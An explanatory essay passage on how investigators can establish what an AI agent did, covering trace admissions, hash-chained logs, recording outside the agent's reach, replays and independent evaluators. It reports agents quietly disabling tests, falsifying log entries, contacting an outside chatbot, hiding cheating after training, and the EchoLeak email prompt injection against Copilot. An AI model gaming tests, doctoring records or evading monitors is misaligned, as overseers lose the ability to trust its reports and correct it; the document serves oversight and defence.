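An investigator can use each of these guesses to decide which record to look for. For example, the software around the model might have cut the list of files short, leaving out Arya's. The model's transcript would show only the shortened list, so nobody could tell from it that anything had gone wrong. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to log the inputs and outputs of every component, including the software that passes text between the model and its tools.

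Investigators can use the framework to find possible causes, but not to determine which ones mattered. All four guesses about Arya could be true at once, and the agent might have ranked Tim first even without the referral line.

Establishing whether an agent knew an act was forbidden can be even harder. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email whose hidden instructions led the assistant to reveal confidential information. The assistant may have mistaken these instructions for its user's, or it may have recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. Public information about the flaw doesn't show which, and an event log would look the same in both cases.

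An agent's trace might show whether it considered a rule before breaking it. Zhang describes agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable certain tests and then quietly disabled them, which is good evidence that they had considered the rule. An agent's answer to a later question is weaker evidence, as the replays of Mythos 5 showed.

### How much an admission proves

An overseer who finds no admission in a trace can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to work out how likely the agent is to be guilty. This requires knowing how often guilty and innocent agents write admissions. The figures below are made up for illustration.

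Suppose that 5 percent of runs involve misconduct, that 25 percent of guilty traces admit it, and that 1 percent of innocent traces contain a false admission. An agent might falsely admit misconduct by describing a shortcut as cheating when the user had allowed it. The chance that a run with an admission involved misconduct is

(0.05 × 0.25) ÷ (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0125 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 57%

The fraction divides the share of all runs that are guilty and contain an admission by the share of all runs that contain an admission, true or false. The calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 runs, 500 of them guilty and 9,500 innocent. The second column of figures shows the results if 80 percent of guilty runs contain an admission.

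| | 25% of guilty traces admit it | 80% of guilty traces admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, with an admission | 500 × 0.25 = 125 | 500 × 0.80 = 400 |
| Guilty, silent | 500 − 125 = 375 | 500 − 400 = 100 |
| Innocent, with a false admission | 9,500 × 0.01 = 95 | 9,500 × 0.01 = 95 |
| Innocent, silent | 9,500 − 95 = 9,405 | 9,500 − 95 = 9,405 |
| Chance of misconduct after an admission | 125 ÷ (125 + 95) ≈ 57% | 400 ÷ (400 + 95) ≈ 81% |
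| Chance of misconduct after silence | 375 ÷ (375 + 9,405) ≈ 3.8% | 100 ÷ (100 + 9,405) ≈ 1.1% |

With the less candid agents, an admission raises the chance of misconduct from 5 to 57 percent, while silence lowers it only to 3.8 percent. An admission is stronger evidence than silence because innocent agents rarely write one, while most guilty agents and nearly all innocent ones are silent.

A run without an admission has only a 3.8 percent chance of involving misconduct, but such runs include 375 of the 500 that do. An overseer who investigated only admissions would miss three-quarters of the misconduct, compared with a fifth for the more candid agents.

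How much an admission proves depends heavily on how often innocent traces contain one. If 5 percent of innocent traces contained an admission instead of 1 percent, there would be 475 false admissions alongside the 125 true ones, and only 21 percent of admissions would be true. Agents can also falsify entries, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face, so an investigator should check whether the agent that apparently made an admission actually wrote it.

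Nobody knows these rates exactly. Developers can estimate them in tests where they know which agents misbehaved, but an agent that detects signs of a test may disclose more or less than it would in ordinary use.

### What a hash chain proves

Before relying on an admission or any other entry, the overseer needs to know that nobody has changed it since it was written. A hash chain can help. It uses a hash function, a formula that turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint.

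A log for Arya's case could work like this:

1. The platform records "10:14, opened Tim's work history" and computes the entry's fingerprint, say 7c1e. (Real fingerprints are much longer.)
2. It records "10:16, saved the shortlist", adds 7c1e to that entry, and computes the fingerprint of the two together, say b402.
3. It adds b402 to the third entry, computes a new fingerprint, and continues in the same way.

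In symbols, each fingerprint is

Fₙ = H(entryₙ, Fₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and Fₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint.

Suppose someone at the company changes the first entry to "opened Arya's work history". The entry's fingerprint is no longer 7c1e, but the second entry still contains 7c1e, so anyone who recomputes the chain will notice the mismatch. The company could put the new fingerprint into the second entry, but that would change the second entry's fingerprint, so the company would have to update every later entry too.

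A computer can redo a whole chain quickly, so the chain proves little if the company holds the only copy. The company has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor, every night. If it then changes or deletes an earlier entry, the chain will no longer match the auditor's fingerprint. It can still rewrite entries made since it last gave the auditor a fingerprint, just as the SEC's two-day deadline left executives a little room to backdate their options.

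An unbroken chain shows only that the log has not changed since the auditor received the fingerprint. It does not show that an entry was true when the platform wrote it. If the platform relies on the agent to report which files it opened, and the agent falsely reports opening Arya's, the chain will preserve the false entry. The chain also cannot reveal an action that the platform never recorded.

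Hash chains take little computing power. The main drawbacks are that the company needs an arrangement with the outsider and has to correct a mistaken entry by adding a new one instead of editing it.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

A company can make log entries more likely to be true by recording them where the agent can't change them. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, that developers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure. The display matters because a reviewer who sees a doctored version of an accurate log will still be misled.

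Rein thinks that current agents are still relatively bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. In one case Rein cites, an agent used the internet's address system to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But stopping the run took another two and a half hours, so even a prompt warning may not prevent harm.

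In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing. An agent skilled at hacking might find similar ones, though these findings don't mean that an agent has exploited the vulnerabilities.

Keeping the log separate from the agent takes engineering work and is less convenient. For example, if a company let the agents that write its software also maintain its logging software, it would have to check those changes especially carefully.

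The recording system should also attach a time to every action, so that investigators don't have to reconstruct times as they did after the Hugging Face attack. Times take up almost no space, but the model, its tools and the outside systems may run on different computers, whose clocks have to agree. If one clock is four seconds slow, an agent may appear to have opened a file after writing about it.

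### Saving what the agent saw

The referral line might disappear from Tim's file when the company updates its records. If the company kept only the current version, it might sincerely tell the court that the agent never saw a referral. A saved copy of the agent's input from the time of the ranking would prevent this mistake.

Complete snapshots of a model's input can get very large, because the input grows as the model works. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps, and each step adds 1,000 words to its input. A company that saves the full input before every step will store about 125 million words, since the input averages about 250,000 words. If it saves each new piece of text once and records which pieces were in the input at each step, it will need little more than 500,000 words. But it must also record every deletion and summary, or it will rebuild an input that the model never had.

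Even a perfect copy of the input may leave out something important about the tools. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent using a web browser, where screenshots may not show whether the agent or the user agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. They recommend recording a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after its use. Much of this information may belong to the user or another company, and the developer would have to ask them for it.

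Taylor and colleagues warn that future models might store their memories as lists of numbers instead of text. A developer could then save everything a model had available and still be unable to read it.

### Checking for missing actions

A log can't prove that it is complete, so someone has to compare it with a second source. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company did its own forensic analysis and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face's records are especially useful because OpenAI didn't produce them. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behavior to realize that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

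An investigator could pick 100 of those actions at random and look for each one in the agents' transcripts. If 3 percent of the actions were missing from the transcripts, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Finding all 100 would therefore be fairly strong evidence that no more than 3 percent were missing. But 3 percent of 17,600 is about 530 actions, which could include the most serious ones.

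Random checks are also poor at catching deliberate concealment. If someone removed only the five most incriminating actions, a sample of 100 would have less than a 3 percent chance of including any of them. It would be better to check every serious action in the second source first, then use a random sample to look for accidental gaps.

The second source has to be independent too. If the platform's event log and the company's weekly report both draw on the same faulty software, they will agree and both be wrong. An independent record often belongs to another company, which may want to keep it confidential or may not have recorded enough detail to match individual actions.

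### Replaying the decision

None of these records shows whether the referral line affected the ranking. To find out, an investigator has to replay the ranking with and without the line. Suppose the agent puts Tim ahead of Arya in 60 of 100 replays with the line and 40 of 100 without it. The gap of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the line probably had some effect. With only 25 replays of each version, the margin would be about 27 points, and a gap of 20 could easily be due to chance.

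Even with thousands of replays, Arya wouldn't know for certain whether the line about the referral changed the result of the original run. Suppose the agent's true rate of favoring Tim is 60 percent with the line and 40 percent without it, and the line never counts against him. Then the line made the difference in 20 of every 60 runs that favored him, so there is a one-in-three chance that it cost Arya the better ranking. The line would have to more than double the rate at which the agent favored Tim for it to be more likely than not that it decided her case.

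An investigator can also use replays to test the reason in the trace. If the agent wrote that it preferred Tim for his experience, she can give Arya five more years of experience and see whether the ranking changes. If the ranking almost never changes, the stated reason probably wasn't enough to explain the choice.

To make replays resemble the original, Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of the model and the surrounding software. They also recommend recording settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. With the seed, an investigator may be able to reproduce the original run and then repeat it without the referral line. This won't always work, because small differences in how computers calculate can change a model's output.

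Replaying a ranking is fairly easy, but an agent's task can take days and depend on websites that have since changed. The investigator then has to simulate the tools, and the model may detect the simulation. The developer also has to keep old models working, including unreleased ones. Otherwise the model may no longer be available, as investigators found after the Hugging Face attack.

### Keeping records and leaving traces alone

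Arya asked for feedback a month after the decision. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. It might not detect a biased ranking as a violation, so the evidence could be gone before she had reason to ask for it. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default.

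Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if someone needs to investigate. They suggest a longer initial period where incidents are more likely or could do more harm, such as when agents help people make financial decisions. Hiring seems to call for a longer period too, because a rejected applicant may take months to suspect that anything was wrong.

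The drawbacks of keeping a complete log are partly storage but mainly privacy. A hiring agent's log contains the work history of everyone who applied, which thieves or curious employees could misuse. A company could delete the files and keep only their fingerprints in the hash chain. If Arya later produced a copy of her application, the company could check that it matched the one the agent had opened. Without a copy, nobody could recover the referral line from the fingerprint.

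The value of the trace also depends on how the developer trained the model. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which found that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating could teach them to hide it. In the made-up figures above, such training might cut the share of runs with misconduct in which the model admits it from 80 to 25 percent. The overseer might mistake the drop in admissions for an improvement. But the chance that a run without an admission involved misconduct would rise from 1.1 to 3.8 percent, even if the amount of misconduct hadn't changed.

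A developer that avoids rewarding models for how their traces look gives up an easy way to discourage cheating visible in them, and has to accept traces that are messy or embarrassing.

### Who checks the records

METR has proposed that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR's July 2026 proposal asks for investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff and run all the models involved. They could also search the training data for similar incidents, and ideally retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behavior disappears. This would help them find system factors that no log of a single run could show. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

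Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic also wants evaluators not to own shares in the company they assess. This access could let METR examine records before an incident instead of waiting to be invited in afterwards, though Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

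Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers. It warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect a company's decisions.

This approach would work well for a claim about logging. If a developer claimed to record every tool call, an evaluator could give an agent a task with a known list of actions and check whether each one appears in the log. She would then need to repeat the test with an agent that was trying to avoid the log, because the first test would show only that the system records agents that aren't hiding anything.
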